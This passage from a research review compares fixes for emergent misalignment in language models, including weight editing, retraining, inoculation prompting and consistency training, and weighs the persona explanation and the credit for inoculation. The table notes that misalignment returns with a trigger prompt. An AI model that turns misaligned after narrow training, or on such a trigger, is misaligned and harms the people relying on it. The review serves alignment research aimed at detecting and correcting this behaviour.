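| Editing the weights afterwards | No reliable reduction | Returned with a trigger prompt | No selective benefit | Yes |
| Retraining on good answers | 0.1% after 120 secure-code examples | 0.41% after 10,000 chat examples | Weakened more by secure code than by health advice | No |
| Inoculation prompting | About 20% to 3% | Up to 31% | Kept | No |
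| Early stopping | No detectable increase for code; failed for medical advice | Depends on the model | 93% kept on average for code | No, but needs saved copies |
| Inoculation, then consistency training | Near zero | Near zero | Unknown | No |

The behavioural fixes are easier to apply, and their weaknesses are better known because researchers have tested more of them with cues. Concept ablation fine-tuning is the strongest candidate for correcting misalignment better than they do, since it seems to preserve the narrow skill and follows directly from an internal explanation. To show that it does, researchers would need to compare it with inoculation followed by consistency training, using the same model, data and test cues, and retaining the same amount of the narrow skill. Schreiber and Goldstein note that earlier fixes had each been tried on at most two models, none larger than 32 billion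 parameters. In their own study, insecure code produced consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion.

### Who gets the credit for inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting would support the persona account if that account had led researchers to it. The main text of Tan and colleagues' paper does not cite Wang and colleagues, and it mentions activation-changing methods only as alternatives. It does describe emergent misalignment as a shift away from the default assistant persona, caused by signs of malice in the training data, but Betley's team had already proposed a similar explanation based on the teaching-material control, which Tan's team treats as a form of inoculation.

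The team also tested the role of characters without looking inside the model. They taught a Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals, then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Using "You are Bob" as the system prompt during this second round of training reduced the model's later tendency to speak Spanish about as well as a prompt asking for Spanish directly. "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals.

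Internal measurements have since helped to explain why inoculation works. Nadaf calculated how far the first training step on insecure code would push a model towards misaligned answers. An inoculation prompt reduced the push, and a scrambled prompt of the same length had only about a tenth of the effect. Nadaf did not continue the training to see whether the smaller push led to less misalignment. The fix came from behavioural research before the internal evidence was available, so inoculation prompting supports the persona account as an explanation but does not show that the account leads to new fixes.
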